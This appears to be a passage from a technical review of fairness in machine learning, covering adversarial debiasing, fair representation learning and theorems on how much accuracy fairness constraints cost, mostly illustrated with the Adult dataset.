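A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a noisy vector $Z$ and learns to rebuild the input from it. Louizos and colleagues give the decoder the sensitive attribute as a separate input, so the encoder gains little by storing it in $Z$ as well. They train on the label at the same time, because removing an attribute that is correlated with the label can otherwise leave a representation that is useless for the task. But the label can also carry information about the attribute back into $Z$. To remove it, they add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

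$$\left\| \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,A_i=0} \psi(z_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1} \psi(z_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the group sizes and $\psi$ turns a representation into a list of features. If $\psi(z)$ is $z$, the penalty compares averages, much as $L_z$ does. If $\psi(z)$ is the pair $(z, z^2)$, the penalty also detects differences in spread. In the two-prototype example, the first probability averages 0.5 in both groups, but its square averages 0.25 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, so the penalty is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ instead of zero. Louizos and colleagues use a much richer $\psi$ that approximates a Gaussian kernel. With the exact kernel and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

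They compared their autoencoder with the prototype method on the same three datasets. To measure leakage, they tried to recover the attribute from each representation with logistic regression and with a random forest, which can find nonlinear patterns. On Adult, the prototype method had the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap, but the random forest could still recover the attribute from its representation. The autoencoder removed more of the attribute but was less accurate. The method with the better trade-off therefore depended on whether bias meant the parity gap or leakage.

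The Health dataset seems a weak test of the trade-off, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital and all the classifiers seemed to predict "no hospital" for everybody. Such a classifier has 85% accuracy and a parity gap of zero without any debiasing.

In another experiment by Louizos and colleagues, accuracy rose when information was removed. The task was to identify 38 people from photographs of their faces, and the attribute to remove was the direction of the light, in five categories. Logistic regression could identify the lighting 96% of the time from the raw images and 57% of the time from the encoder's representation. Accuracy on identity rose from 78% to about 85%. The direction of the light is unrelated to a person's identity, so the encoder could discard it without losing anything useful. However, the 78% came from logistic regression on raw pixels and the 85% from a neural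 model, so some of the gain may be due to the better model.

In a domain-adaptation test on product reviews, the autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues was more accurate than the adversarial network of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues on 9 of 12 pairs of product categories. Its accuracy averaged about two points higher across all 12. Louizos and colleagues took the adversarial results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the experiments. Even so, an adversary was evidently not the only way to get this kind of invariance, and it was not clearly the best. Edwards and Storkey wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer MMD over an adversary.

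### The first adversary for fairness

Edwards and Storkey kept the three aims of the prototype method (rebuild the input, predict the label, hide the attribute) but replaced the formula for hiding the attribute with a trained adversary. The encoder and the adversary each had one to three hidden layers, and the prediction layer was a logistic regression. They used two datasets, Adult and Diabetes. In Adult, the attribute was gender. Diabetes contained about 100,000 US hospital records, and the task was to predict readmission, with race, reduced to Caucasian or not, as the attribute.

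They compared the adversarial method with the prototype method using the summary score from the previous section, accuracy minus $t$ times the parity gap. The adversarial method had the better average score at every $t$ from 0 to 3 on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of $t$ on Adult and up to about $t = 2$ on Diabetes. Each method had the same 100 random settings on each of five data splits, which made the comparison fairer than many later ones.

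It shows little about how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fair, though, because neither method is a plain network. The results at $t = 0$, where only accuracy counts, are a poor substitute, because the adversary's term had a substantial influence on nearly all the networks Edwards and Storkey trained. They drew the weight on that term uniformly from 0 to 50 and the weight on the task loss uniformly from 0 to 10, so $\lambda$, the ratio of the first to the second, falls below 0.1 in only about one setting in a hundred.

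Edwards and Storkey also plotted the parity gap on Adult against the relative weight of the adversary. The gap shrank roughly in proportion as the weight grew, until adding more had little effect. Both methods were difficult to train. The prototype method was sensitive to its settings and often got stuck. Edwards and Storkey warn that the dynamic between encoder and adversary is unstable in adversarial models, and they call for theory, "or at least heuristics", to make training more reliable.

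### Which examples the adversary trains on

Companies often know the sensitive attribute for only a few of their users. Beutel and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the full Adult training set and the adversary on a separate sample of 500 to 4,000 people, usually 2,000. Without an adversary, their network had an accuracy of 82.33% and a parity gap of 19.11 points. The true positive rates of men and women differed by 5.9 points, and the true negative rates by 10.8.

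The plain network's parity gap is close to the base-rate gap in the data. Beutel and colleagues report that 30.6% of the men and 16.5% of the women earn over $50,000, but the figure for women seems to be a mistake. They also say that 67% of the people are men and that women make up 15% of the high earners. Combined with the figure for men, this implies that about 11% of the women are high earners, which makes the base-rate gap about 20 points.

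Adding an adversary mostly lowered accuracy and improved fairness. The effect was much stronger when the adversary's sample had equal numbers of men and women than when it had the full data's two-thirds majority of men. Every fairness measure improved more with the balanced sample, accuracy fell more, and results varied less over ten runs. The balanced sample may simply have moved the network further along the same trade-off curve, as a larger $\lambda$ should also do, so these results don't show that balanced data makes the trade-off worse. Beutel and colleagues also report that tuning $\lambda$ more finely gave better compromises.

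(Beutel and colleagues set every network's threshold so that the overall share of positive predictions matched the training data. A debiased network could not close the gap merely by predicting high incomes for fewer men. It also had to predict them for more women.)

The sample's mix of incomes also affected the results. Training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalize true positive rates, and training it only on low earners did the most to equalize true negative rates, as the theory of equal opportunity predicts. In most cases, even 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect.

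### Objectives matched to fairness criteria

Madras and colleagues handled unbalanced groups by changing the adversary's loss instead of its data. Their score adds the adversary's accuracies on the two groups, so a large group counts no more than a small one. For equalized odds, they add its accuracies on the four combinations of group and label and subtract 2, so an adversary that guesses still scores 0. For equal opportunity, they keep only the two terms for one label.

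On Adult, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder with each objective, froze it, and trained a new classifier on the representation with no fairness term. They repeated this for a range of adversary weights, took the median of seven runs at each weight, and plotted the Pareto front. When the gap on a fairness criterion was small, the objective designed for that criterion tended to give the highest accuracy. For demographic parity, it also did better than the loss Edwards and Storkey used. Results elsewhere on the curves were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The medians hide some of that instability, because the median of seven runs can come from a successful run even if three fail.

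Their transfer test went much further than the one from 2013. On Heritage Health, they trained an encoder to rebuild the patient's record while hiding whether the patient was over 70. Then they used the frozen representation for ten new tasks, each of which was to predict whether the patient had made an insurance claim for a certain group of conditions. The paper lists the equalized-odds gap for each task, here the sum of the two differences in error rates. Averaging over the ten tasks gives:

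| What the new classifier trained on | Average equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|
| The raw data | 0.261 |
| Representation from a plain network | 0.244 |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its output | 0.232 |
| Representation from a network with an output-level adversary | 0.249 |
| Representation from a network with a representation-level adversary | 0.158 |

The representation-level adversary gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. An output-level adversary barely helped, which fits the argument that it leaves the attribute in the representation for later classifiers to use. The paper's text gives the average improvement over the raw data as about 20%, but the figures for the ten tasks give about 40%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Madras and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as only marginally worse than that of the other transferred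 representations.

A newly trained attacker predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy from the adversarial representation and 78.7% from the plain one. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%. If leakage is measured as accuracy above that baseline, the adversary removed over half of it.

Few later studies followed this example. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) criticize recent evaluations for focusing on the single task used in training. This rewards an encoder for keeping only what that task needs, so a method can show a small accuracy loss on that task while its representation is of little use for anything else.

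### Who bore the extra errors on Adult

Zhang and colleagues reported the result that is easiest to check, because they printed the full counts of right and wrong predictions. They trained a model on Adult twice, once without an adversary and once with an output-level adversary that enforces equalized odds between men and women. (Their projection update keeps the task gradient from helping the adversary.) Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which they call a small effect. The test set had 5,421 women and 10,860 men:

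| | Women, plain | Women, debiased | Men, plain | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| False negatives | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| All errors | 385 | 576 | 1,891 | 1,949 |
| Error rate | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |

The debiased model made 249 more errors, 191 of them on women, who made up a third of the test set. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points for women and 0.5 for men. Joint error rose by about four points, well over twice the drop in overall accuracy.

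Among women, false positives (low earners predicted to have high incomes) rose by 193, while false negatives (high earners the model missed) fell by two. Among men, false positives fell by 164 and false negatives rose by 222. These changes brought the two groups' error rates close together. The false positive rate went from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate stayed at about 45% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. The model thus gave high-earning women and men similar chances of a correct prediction almost entirely by missing more of the men.

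Whether women are worse off depends on how the predictions are used, which accuracy does not take into account. If a lender approved everyone with a predicted high income, the number of approved women would rise from 445 to 640, and most of the "errors" would be loans to women who would have been rejected under the plain model. If a tax office used the same predictions to choose people for audits, those women would be selected for audits they would have avoided under the plain model.

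The parity gap also shrank, from 17 points to 10, although the adversary wasn't enforcing parity. A useful classifier that satisfied equalized odds would still have had a parity gap, because 30% of the men in the test set and 11% of the women were high earners.

It is unclear how much of the 1.5-point loss was unavoidable. Different base rates alone don't force a loss under equalized odds, so it must come from imperfect inputs, the limits of the model or the training. The model was a logistic regression with no hidden layers, so this famous result is weak evidence about deep networks. At first the models got stuck during training and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues got around this by increasing the adversary weight with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. They call the method "often touchy" because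 wrong settings make training diverge quickly. They report only one run per model, so it is unknown whether a 1.5-point loss is typical.

### Shared data and missing baselines

The neural and adversarial reports differ in what they compared their methods with, and this limits what they can say about cost:

| Report | How it hides the attribute | Comparison on Adult | Form of the Adult results |
|---|---|---|---|
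| Zemel and colleagues | Penalty on differences in group averages | Logistic regression and two fair classifiers | Bar charts |
| Louizos and colleagues | Separate input for the attribute, plus MMD | Prototype method, and the autoencoder without MMD | Bar charts |
| Edwards and Storkey | Adversary on the representation | Prototype method | Curves |
| Beutel and colleagues | Adversary on the representation, trained on a small sample | The same network without an adversary | Exact figures for the plain network, curves for the rest |
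| Madras and colleagues | Adversary on the representation, with a loss for each criterion | Plain network and an earlier adversarial loss | Curves |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversary on the output and the true label | The same logistic regression without an adversary | Exact figures for both |

*Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2018) trained an adversarial network to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The network was more accurate than COMPAS, a risk score used in several US states, and came closer to meeting two of three fairness criteria. This comparison doesn't show whether debiasing reduced accuracy, because COMPAS is a different model. A neural network without an adversary might have been even more accurate.

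All six reports in the table used Adult, and their other tests of fair classification also used tabular data. Zhang and colleagues also reduced gender bias in a model that completes word analogies, but that model predicts word vectors and is not a classifier. Zhao and Gordon also tested their theory on Adult. Adult is poorly suited to testing whether fairness must reduce accuracy in general, because its base-rate gap is so large that even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity by about 19 points. Any method that enforces parity on Adult must therefore lose accuracy if the original classifier is accurate enough, and that loss does not show what would happen on data with equal base rates. The networks were also small (Beutel and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 128 units), which leaves open how adversarial training affects large models of text or images.

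None of the reports estimated the best accuracy that any method could reach at a given level of fairness. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of a 1.5-point drop in accuracy was unavoidable. When one method was more accurate than another at the same fairness gap, at least some of the less accurate method's loss was avoidable, but the comparison didn't show how much of the more accurate method's loss was.

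It was also uncertain how thoroughly the methods had removed the attribute. Edwards and Storkey, like Beutel and colleagues, measured the gaps in the classifier's decisions but did not report training a new attacker to predict the attribute from the representation. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) later re-examined this question with eight methods, including the prototypes, the variational fair autoencoder and an adversarial method. It argues that encoders without randomness should still allow an attacker to predict the attribute accurately, while noisy encoders can in principle remove it. Louizos and colleagues had similarly found in 2015 that the noise from drawing a random sample of $Z$ for each person, instead of using its average, made the representation harder to link to the attribute.

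## What theory proves about the loss of accuracy

The early reports lacked an estimate of the best attainable accuracy. Theorems can help provide one because they hold for every classifier, however it is trained. They show that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and that the size of the loss depends on the fairness criterion, the inputs and whether the classifier may use the sensitive attribute.

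### A lower bound from base rates

The best-known result is due to Zhao and Gordon. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates of the two groups, $r_0$ and $r_1$ the shares of each group that the classifier accepts (gives a positive prediction), and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the groups' error rates. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, so that $r_0 = r_1$, then

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

The joint error is therefore at least the base-rate gap. The proof has three steps:

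1. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the base rate and the share of people accepted, so $e_0 \ge |p_0 - r_0|$ and $e_1 \ge |p_1 - r_1|$. If 60 of 100 people have a positive label and the classifier accepts 40, it must reject at least 20 people with a positive label.
2. Going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by way of $r_0$ and $r_1$ can't be shorter than going directly: $|p_0 - p_1| \le |p_0 - r_0| + |r_0 - r_1| + |r_1 - p_1|$.
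3. Under parity the middle term is zero. By step 1, the other two terms are at most $e_0$ and $e_1$, which gives the result.

Keeping the middle term gives a version for approximate parity:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1| - |r_0 - r_1|$$

Zhao and Gordon extend this to representations by replacing the parity gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $Z$. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in the same set of representations, over all possible sets. It equals the score of the best possible adversary as Madras and colleagues define it, and no classifier built on $Z$ can have a larger parity gap. If the base-rate gap is 40 points and the best adversary scores 0.1, every classifier built on $Z$ has a joint error of at least 30%. A poorly trained adversary scores too low, which would make the bound look stricter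 than it is.

Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, and the inputs reveal each person's label exactly. A perfect classifier accepts 60 people from group 0 and 20 from group 1, a parity gap of 40 points. A classifier that satisfies parity could accept 40 from each. It would wrongly reject 20 people in group 0 and wrongly accept 20 in group 1, for an average error of 20%. Accepting 60 from each group would put all 40 errors in group 1, and accepting 20 from each would put them all in group 0. No classifier that satisfies parity makes fewer than 40 errors, so the bound is exact here. With a permitted parity gap of 10 points, the minimum falls to 30 errors.

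The average is 20% only because the groups are the same size. If group 1 made up a tenth of the population, a classifier could accept 60% of each group and have an overall error of 4%.

### Equalized odds and conditional representations

In the same example, the perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore zero under equalized odds, compared with 20 points under demographic parity.

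Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) turned this observation into a training method in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. They use two adversaries, one for each label (negative and positive). The encoder has to make the groups indistinguishable within each label, but it can retain information about the label, even when that also reveals something about the group. If the encoder succeeds completely, every classifier built on $Z$ satisfies equalized odds.

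Under equalized odds the lower bound can vanish, but it doesn't always, although Zhao and colleagues write that it does. The parity gap in this case equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For a perfect classifier that difference is 1, so the parity gap equals the base-rate gap and the bound is zero. A classifier that accepts everybody also satisfies equalized odds, but its parity gap is zero, so the full bound of 40 points applies.

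Conditional representations therefore allow high accuracy but don't guarantee it. However, Zhao and colleagues prove that under equalized odds, the joint error (the sum of the two groups' error rates) is at most twice the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If those rates are 5% and 10%, the joint error can't exceed 30%. In the example, the same rates would give a joint error of 14% (8% in group 0 plus 6% in group 1) and a parity gap of 34 percentage points.

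Zhao and colleagues' training objective also gives errors on positive and negative labels equal weight, regardless of how common each label is. They tested the method on Adult and on the COMPAS data, where the task is to predict reoffending and the attribute is race. On COMPAS, every method lost accuracy as the adversary weight grew, but the conditional method lost the least. On Adult, it nearly equalized the two groups' error rates, which differed by about 12 points under the other methods, but its joint error increased. Zhao and colleagues attribute this increase to the equal weighting, since only a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label. If so, part of the loss came from the equal weighting rather than from hiding the attribute.

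### What the bound leaves out

Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives a lower bound on error, whereas the loss of accuracy is the difference between two errors. This distinction matters when the inputs are imperfect. Suppose the classifier in the example knows each person's group but, instead of the exact label, receives a test result that is right 75% of the time in both groups.

With no fairness requirement, the best classifier follows the test in group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1, where even a positive test leaves only a 43% chance of a positive label. Under equalized odds, the best it can do is follow the test in both groups. Under parity, it should accept 35% of each group: everyone in group 1 with a positive test, and about two-thirds of those in group 0. The lowest possible average errors are:

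| Requirement | Inputs reveal the label | Test is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.5% |
| Equalized odds | 0% | 25% |
| Demographic parity | 20% | 31.4% |

The 20% bound holds under parity in both columns, but the error in the second is far above it. Parity reduces accuracy by 20 points with perfect inputs and by only about 9 with the test, because the unrestricted classifier already makes so many errors with the test. Equalized odds, which did not reduce accuracy with perfect inputs, now reduces it by 2.5 points. If the inputs contained no information, the best classifier would reject everybody. It would be wrong 40% of the time and already satisfy parity, so requiring parity would not reduce accuracy, although the bound would still be 20%.

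The same problem arises with real data. On the Adult dataset, exact parity requires a joint error of at least about 20%, but Zhao and Gordon's plain network already had a joint error of 27.5%, so the theorem alone does not prove that this network would have to lose accuracy to satisfy parity.

Zhao and Gordon do include label noise in another theorem. They prove that the gap between the two groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in each group, the distance between the groups' distributions and the disagreement between their best decision rules. Making the groups' representations alike can therefore help equalize their error rates if the other terms are small.

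### What determines the unavoidable loss

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study the loss itself. They describe the best classifier in terms of two probabilities that depend on a person's inputs $x$: the probability of a positive label and the probability of belonging to group 1. For accuracy and the parity gap, with group 1 as the group that an unrestricted classifier favours, their rule is to accept a person when

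$$P(Y=1 \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2} + \kappa \left( P(A=1 \mid x) - P(A=1) \right)$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this is the ordinary rule of accepting anyone more likely than not to have a positive label. A larger $\kappa$ raises the threshold for people who probably belong to the favoured group and lowers it for the others. A user can estimate the two probabilities by ordinary training, combine them with the formula instead of using an adversary, and then change $\kappa$ without retraining.

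Accuracy is lost only on people whose decision changes. Reversing the decision for someone with a 55% chance of a positive label raises the chance of an error from 45% to 55%, while reversing it for someone with a 95% chance raises it from 5% to 95%. Making decisions fairer therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when enough people are close to the threshold, but much more when the classifier is nearly certain about everybody.

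The rule also shows that parity can reduce accuracy when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group has a positive label, but the inputs give different predictions for the two groups. In group 1, 80% of people have a 60% chance of a positive label and the rest have a 10% chance. In group 0, 20% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. The most accurate classifier accepts 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. To close that gap, it must reject people in group 1 who have a 60% chance or accept people in group 0 who have a 40% chance. Each changed decision raises the chance of an error for that person by 20 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls by 6 percentage points, although Zhao and Gordon's lower bound is zero.

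Menon and Williamson's fairness frontier is the curve that gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy for each tolerated gap. The loss is zero when the tolerated gap is at least as large as the gap of the most accurate classifier. Below that point the curve is convex, so each further one-point reduction in the tolerated gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

The steepness of the curve depends on how closely the label and the attribute align. In one of their examples, $x$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the label is positive when $x > 0$, and a person belongs to group 1 when $x > t$. At $t = 0$ the label and the group are identical, so exact parity lowers accuracy by 50 points and leaves the classifier no better than guessing. At $t = 0.5$ the most accurate way to reach parity is to reject two-thirds of group 1, which lowers accuracy by about 17 points. At $t = 0.8$ the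 loss is about 6 points. A theorem in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) also shows that the loss caused by a fairness constraint depends on the alignment between the label and a quantity related to the attribute.

### Using the attribute at prediction time

If the classifier receives the attribute as an input, Menon and Williamson's rule reduces to two fixed thresholds, one for each group. Without the attribute, the threshold has to depend on how much a person resembles the members of a group.

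Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, argue that methods that use the protected attribute during training but not at prediction time are at a disadvantage. These methods, which include many forms of adversarial debiasing, can narrow the gap between groups only through inputs correlated with the attribute. In the paper's simulated hiring data, hair length is irrelevant to the job but correlated with gender. A classifier trained for parity without gender as an input learns to favour long hair, which helps some men and harms women with short hair.

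A small calculation shows why this reduces accuracy. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of male and female applicants and wants to raise women's acceptance rate by 6 points relative to men's. In each group, a tenth of the applicants each have a 45% chance of being qualified, just below the acceptance threshold, regardless of hair length. Eighty percent of the women and 20% of the men have long hair.

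- An employer who may use gender accepts 60% of the women just below the threshold. This changes the decision for 3% of all applicants and costs 0.3 points of accuracy.
- An employer who may use only hair length accepts everyone just below the threshold who has long hair. Women's acceptance rate rises by 8 points and men's by 2, which also narrows the gap by 6. But this changes the decision for 5% of applicants and costs 0.5 points.

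The disadvantage disappears if the other inputs reveal gender perfectly, but then the classifier in effect treats men and women differently. If a law or policy forbids using gender directly, the employer cannot avoid the extra 0.2 points, which result from the ban rather than from parity itself.

### Computing the front from data

Kozdoba and colleagues estimate the best possible trade-off on real data without training a fair representation. They first train an ordinary classifier for each group and calibrate its probabilities, then sort each group into bins by the estimated probability of a positive label. They prove that an optimal representation can treat two people from the same group identically if their probabilities are the same, so this sorting loses nothing important.

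The remaining problem is to decide which bins should share a representation. Kozdoba and colleagues prove that each point in an optimal representation needs people from at most one bin of each group. In the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and perfect inputs, the matching works like this:

- 20% of each group has a positive label and can share one point.
- 40% of each group has a negative label and can share another.
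- The remaining 40% of group 0 has a positive label and the remaining 40% of group 1 has a negative one. If they share a point, any prediction there is wrong for one of the two groups.

The joint error is then 40%, which equals Zhao and Gordon's bound. With a tolerance of 10 points, a tenth of each group can stay unmatched, and the joint error falls to 30%. Real data have many bins with intermediate probabilities, and a standard optimization program finds the best matching.

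Kozdoba and colleagues also prove that representations and classifiers have the same Pareto front for accuracy and the parity gap. This confirms that hiding the attribute in the whole representation need not reduce accuracy more than hiding it in the output, as long as the representation serves a single task.

They computed fronts for the Health data and for two census income datasets, one for California and one for the whole United States. The fronts matched or exceeded five recent methods for fair representations at almost all levels of fairness. No method can truly exceed the optimum, so the few exceptions reflect errors in estimating the front or chance variation in the test data. The computation assumes that the encoder knows the attribute. An adversarial network that doesn't receive it could fall short of this front even with perfect training, for the reason that Lipton and colleagues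 give.

### A frontier for equalized odds

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies equalized odds, also called separation. Xu measures a prediction's usefulness by how much information it contains about the label, and its unfairness by how much information it adds about the group once the label is known.

Xu proves that the frontier is concave if the classifier may use randomness that everyone can see. For instance, a public coin flip could decide which of two classifiers to use, which gives any compromise between their results. Each further reduction in unfairness of the same size therefore lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. Menon and Williamson found much the same for parity.

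Equalized odds and usefulness need not conflict, but Xu identifies conditions under which they do. Both labels must occur in both groups, and among people with the same label, the inputs other than group membership must be independent of it. Under these conditions, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly can be more useful than the best classifier that ignores group membership.

The 75% test in the earlier table meets these conditions. Following the test and ignoring the group gives an error of 25%. Using the group as well reduces the error to 22.5%, but the true positive rate is then 75% in group 0 and zero in group 1. In this special case, the attribute can't help a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly, though it can help one that satisfies parity. Xu acknowledges that real data may not meet the first condition. A classifier that ignores the attribute may then still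 violate equalized odds, and the theorem no longer applies.

On a dataset of about 45,000 bank customers, Xu found that trained networks could stay useful until the violation of equalized odds was nearly zero, but then their usefulness fell steeply. Exact equalized odds could therefore reduce usefulness much more than a close approximation. Some of the fall may be excess loss, however, because the curve was measured on trained networks.

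### Effective and harmless representations

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether debiasing can ever improve a classifier that matters mainly for its accuracy, such as one that diagnoses disease. They define two goals:

- Debiasing is *effective* if a plain network's representation would contain information about the attribute and the debiased one contains none.
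- It is *harmless* if, on the test data, the debiased representation contains as much information about the label as the inputs do.

No representation can achieve both when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The proof divides the inputs into features caused by the condition to be predicted and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. In this proof, a dataset is unbiased if the attribute's features add nothing to the prediction once the condition's features are known.

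If the training data are unbiased, skin colour does not help a plain network predict the label, so debiasing has nothing to remove. If the test data are biased, skin colour does help to predict the label, and removing it discards useful information. Debiasing can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training data are biased and the test data are not, which is impossible when both come from the same distribution.

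How far the result reaches depends on its assumptions, and they are not equally secure.

The weakest assumption is probably that the plain network keeps only the information it needs. This is an idealization that assumes unlimited data, and real networks can store information that is irrelevant to their task. If a plain network has stored skin colour unnecessarily, an adversary could remove it without reducing accuracy, even when training and test data are alike.

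The proof assumes that the inputs divide into two kinds of features, and that a plain representation is free of the attribute whenever the data are unbiased. The second assumption fails in the example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and perfect inputs. The data there count as unbiased because the attribute's features add nothing once the label is known, but the label itself is informative about the attribute. The conclusion still holds, because a simpler argument proves it without dividing the features. Suppose a representation independent of the attribute contained everything the inputs reveal about the label. If a plain network kept only the necessary part of that information, its representation would also be independent of the attribute, so debiasing would have nothing to remove.

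**Fairness means independence from the attribute.** The theorem therefore covers adversaries that enforce demographic parity, but not those that enforce equalized odds.

Debiasing is harmless, in the theorem's sense, only if no information is lost. A representation that turns a 90% probability into 80% has lost information, even though the decision stays the same. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss, so it is compatible with debiasing that removes most of the attribute with only a tiny loss.

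The theory assumes that the test data resemble the training data. If the bias is absent from the test data, debiasing no longer conflicts with accuracy and may improve it. It is hard to tell from the training data alone whether to expect this, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well (Jones and Glocker, 2025, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*). For example, a disease may be more common in one group for biological reasons, or because the group has worse access to healthcare. Someone who knows the field has to judge which differences a model should preserve.

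Jones and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. When they split each dataset at random into training and test data, an adversarial method was either less accurate than a plain network or about as accurate, in both groups. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem's mechanism caused the losses. Jones and colleagues treated these datasets as unbiased, and for unbiased data the theorem implies that debiasing is unnecessary but not that it is harmful. The losses must therefore come from bias already in the data or from the adversarial training itself.

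### Representations reused for new tasks

Researchers debias a representation instead of a single classifier partly so that others can reuse it. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every later use.

The result for demographic parity concerns a change in population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a possible population containing both groups in which it accepts every member of one group and rejects every member of the other, giving a parity gap of 100 points. A representation that allows any classifier other than a constant one therefore can't guarantee parity for all populations.

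The proof relies on extreme populations, and ordinary changes in the population widen the parity gap less. The gap can grow by no more than the sum of the changes in the two groups' distributions, measured by total variation distance. If a representation limits the gap to 5 points and each group's distribution changes by 3 points, the gap can't exceed 11 points. The guarantee of Madras and colleagues also holds when only the task changes, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels.

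Equalized odds depends on the task's labels, and Lechner and colleagues find a conflict even when the population stays the same. They consider two tasks with different labels, at least one of which has unequal base rates. No representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

Suppose the first task is to predict who will repay a loan, and the base rates are 0.6 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. In both groups, half of those who repay and a quarter of those who don't have a positive label for the second task. Because these shares are the same in both groups, a perfect classifier for the second task satisfies equalized odds when used to predict repayment. However, a perfect repayment classifier violates equalized odds when used for the second task. Out of 100 people in group 0, 40 have a positive second label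 and 30 of them repay, so the true positive rate is 75%. Out of 100 people in group 1, 30 have a positive second label and 10 of them repay, so the rate is 33%.

(The theorem as stated needs one exception. If the second label is the exact opposite of the first, a representation that contains only the label satisfies all the conditions.)

The theorem rules out a representation that protects against every possible user, including one who deliberately applies the wrong classifier. A perfect classifier that users trained for their own task would satisfy equalized odds in both cases, so the theorem does not rule out a representation that works well for a particular set of tasks and users.

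Experiments show that reuse can fail in less contrived ways. Pouget and colleagues tested fair representations on new tasks that were only weakly related to the training task. On the Health data, some of the resulting classifiers had larger parity gaps than an unfair baseline. A representation that hid the attribute could not produce large parity gaps for any label on the same population, so these results suggest that the encoders had not removed all information about the attribute.

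## Controlled experiments that vary the adversary or the data

Theorems limit what any classifier can achieve, but a trained network may fall well short of that limit. Researchers try to find out how far short it falls, and why, by changing one part of the set-up, usually the adversary weight or the correlation between label and attribute, while keeping the rest fixed.

### Changing only the adversary weight

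Zhao and Gordon ran a controlled experiment on the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute. Their classifier had three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units. The adversary received the output of the last hidden layer and had one hidden layer of 50 units. They kept the learning rate, optimizer, batch size and number of epochs the same throughout.

| Adversary weight | Error | Joint error | Parity gap | Error on men | Error on women |
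|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points | 19.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 23.6% | 12.4% |

(The last two columns follow from the joint error and the difference between the groups' error rates, which the paper also gives.)

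Up to a weight of 5, debiasing shrank the parity gap by 15.7 points and raised the error by only 0.9 points. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 shrank the gap by only another 0.4 points and raised the error by another 3.5.

These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, as they say, but the bound doesn't explain the rise in error. The joint error exceeded the base-rate gap (19.7 points) even without an adversary. For approximate parity, the bound is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap, which gives 16.5% at weight 5 and 16.9% at weight 50. The bound rises by 0.4 points between these two networks, while the joint error rises by 6.5.

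A steeper loss near exact parity is not suspicious in itself, because Menon and Williamson's frontier also gets steeper as the permitted gap shrinks. A simple calculation shows that at least part of this loss was avoidable, though. Take the weight-5 network and replace a random 12.5% of its predictions with "no" (a low income). Constant answers have no parity gap, so the expected gap falls from 3.2 to 2.8 points, the same as at weight 50. Predicting "no" for everybody gives an error of about 24.6%. The error of the mixture is therefore

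$$0.875 \times 16.6\% + 0.125 \times 24.6\% \approx 17.6\%$$

The weight-50 network's error was 20.1%, of which about 2.5 points are excess loss. That is more than half of the 4.4 points it lost compared with the plain network. The true excess may be larger, because random replacement is a crude way to close a gap and the weight-5 network may not be optimal either.

This would not have shown up in a comparison with the baseline of Hort and colleagues, which replaces predictions of the plain network. Narrowing the gap to 2.8 points that way gives an error of 23.2%, well above the weight-50 network's.

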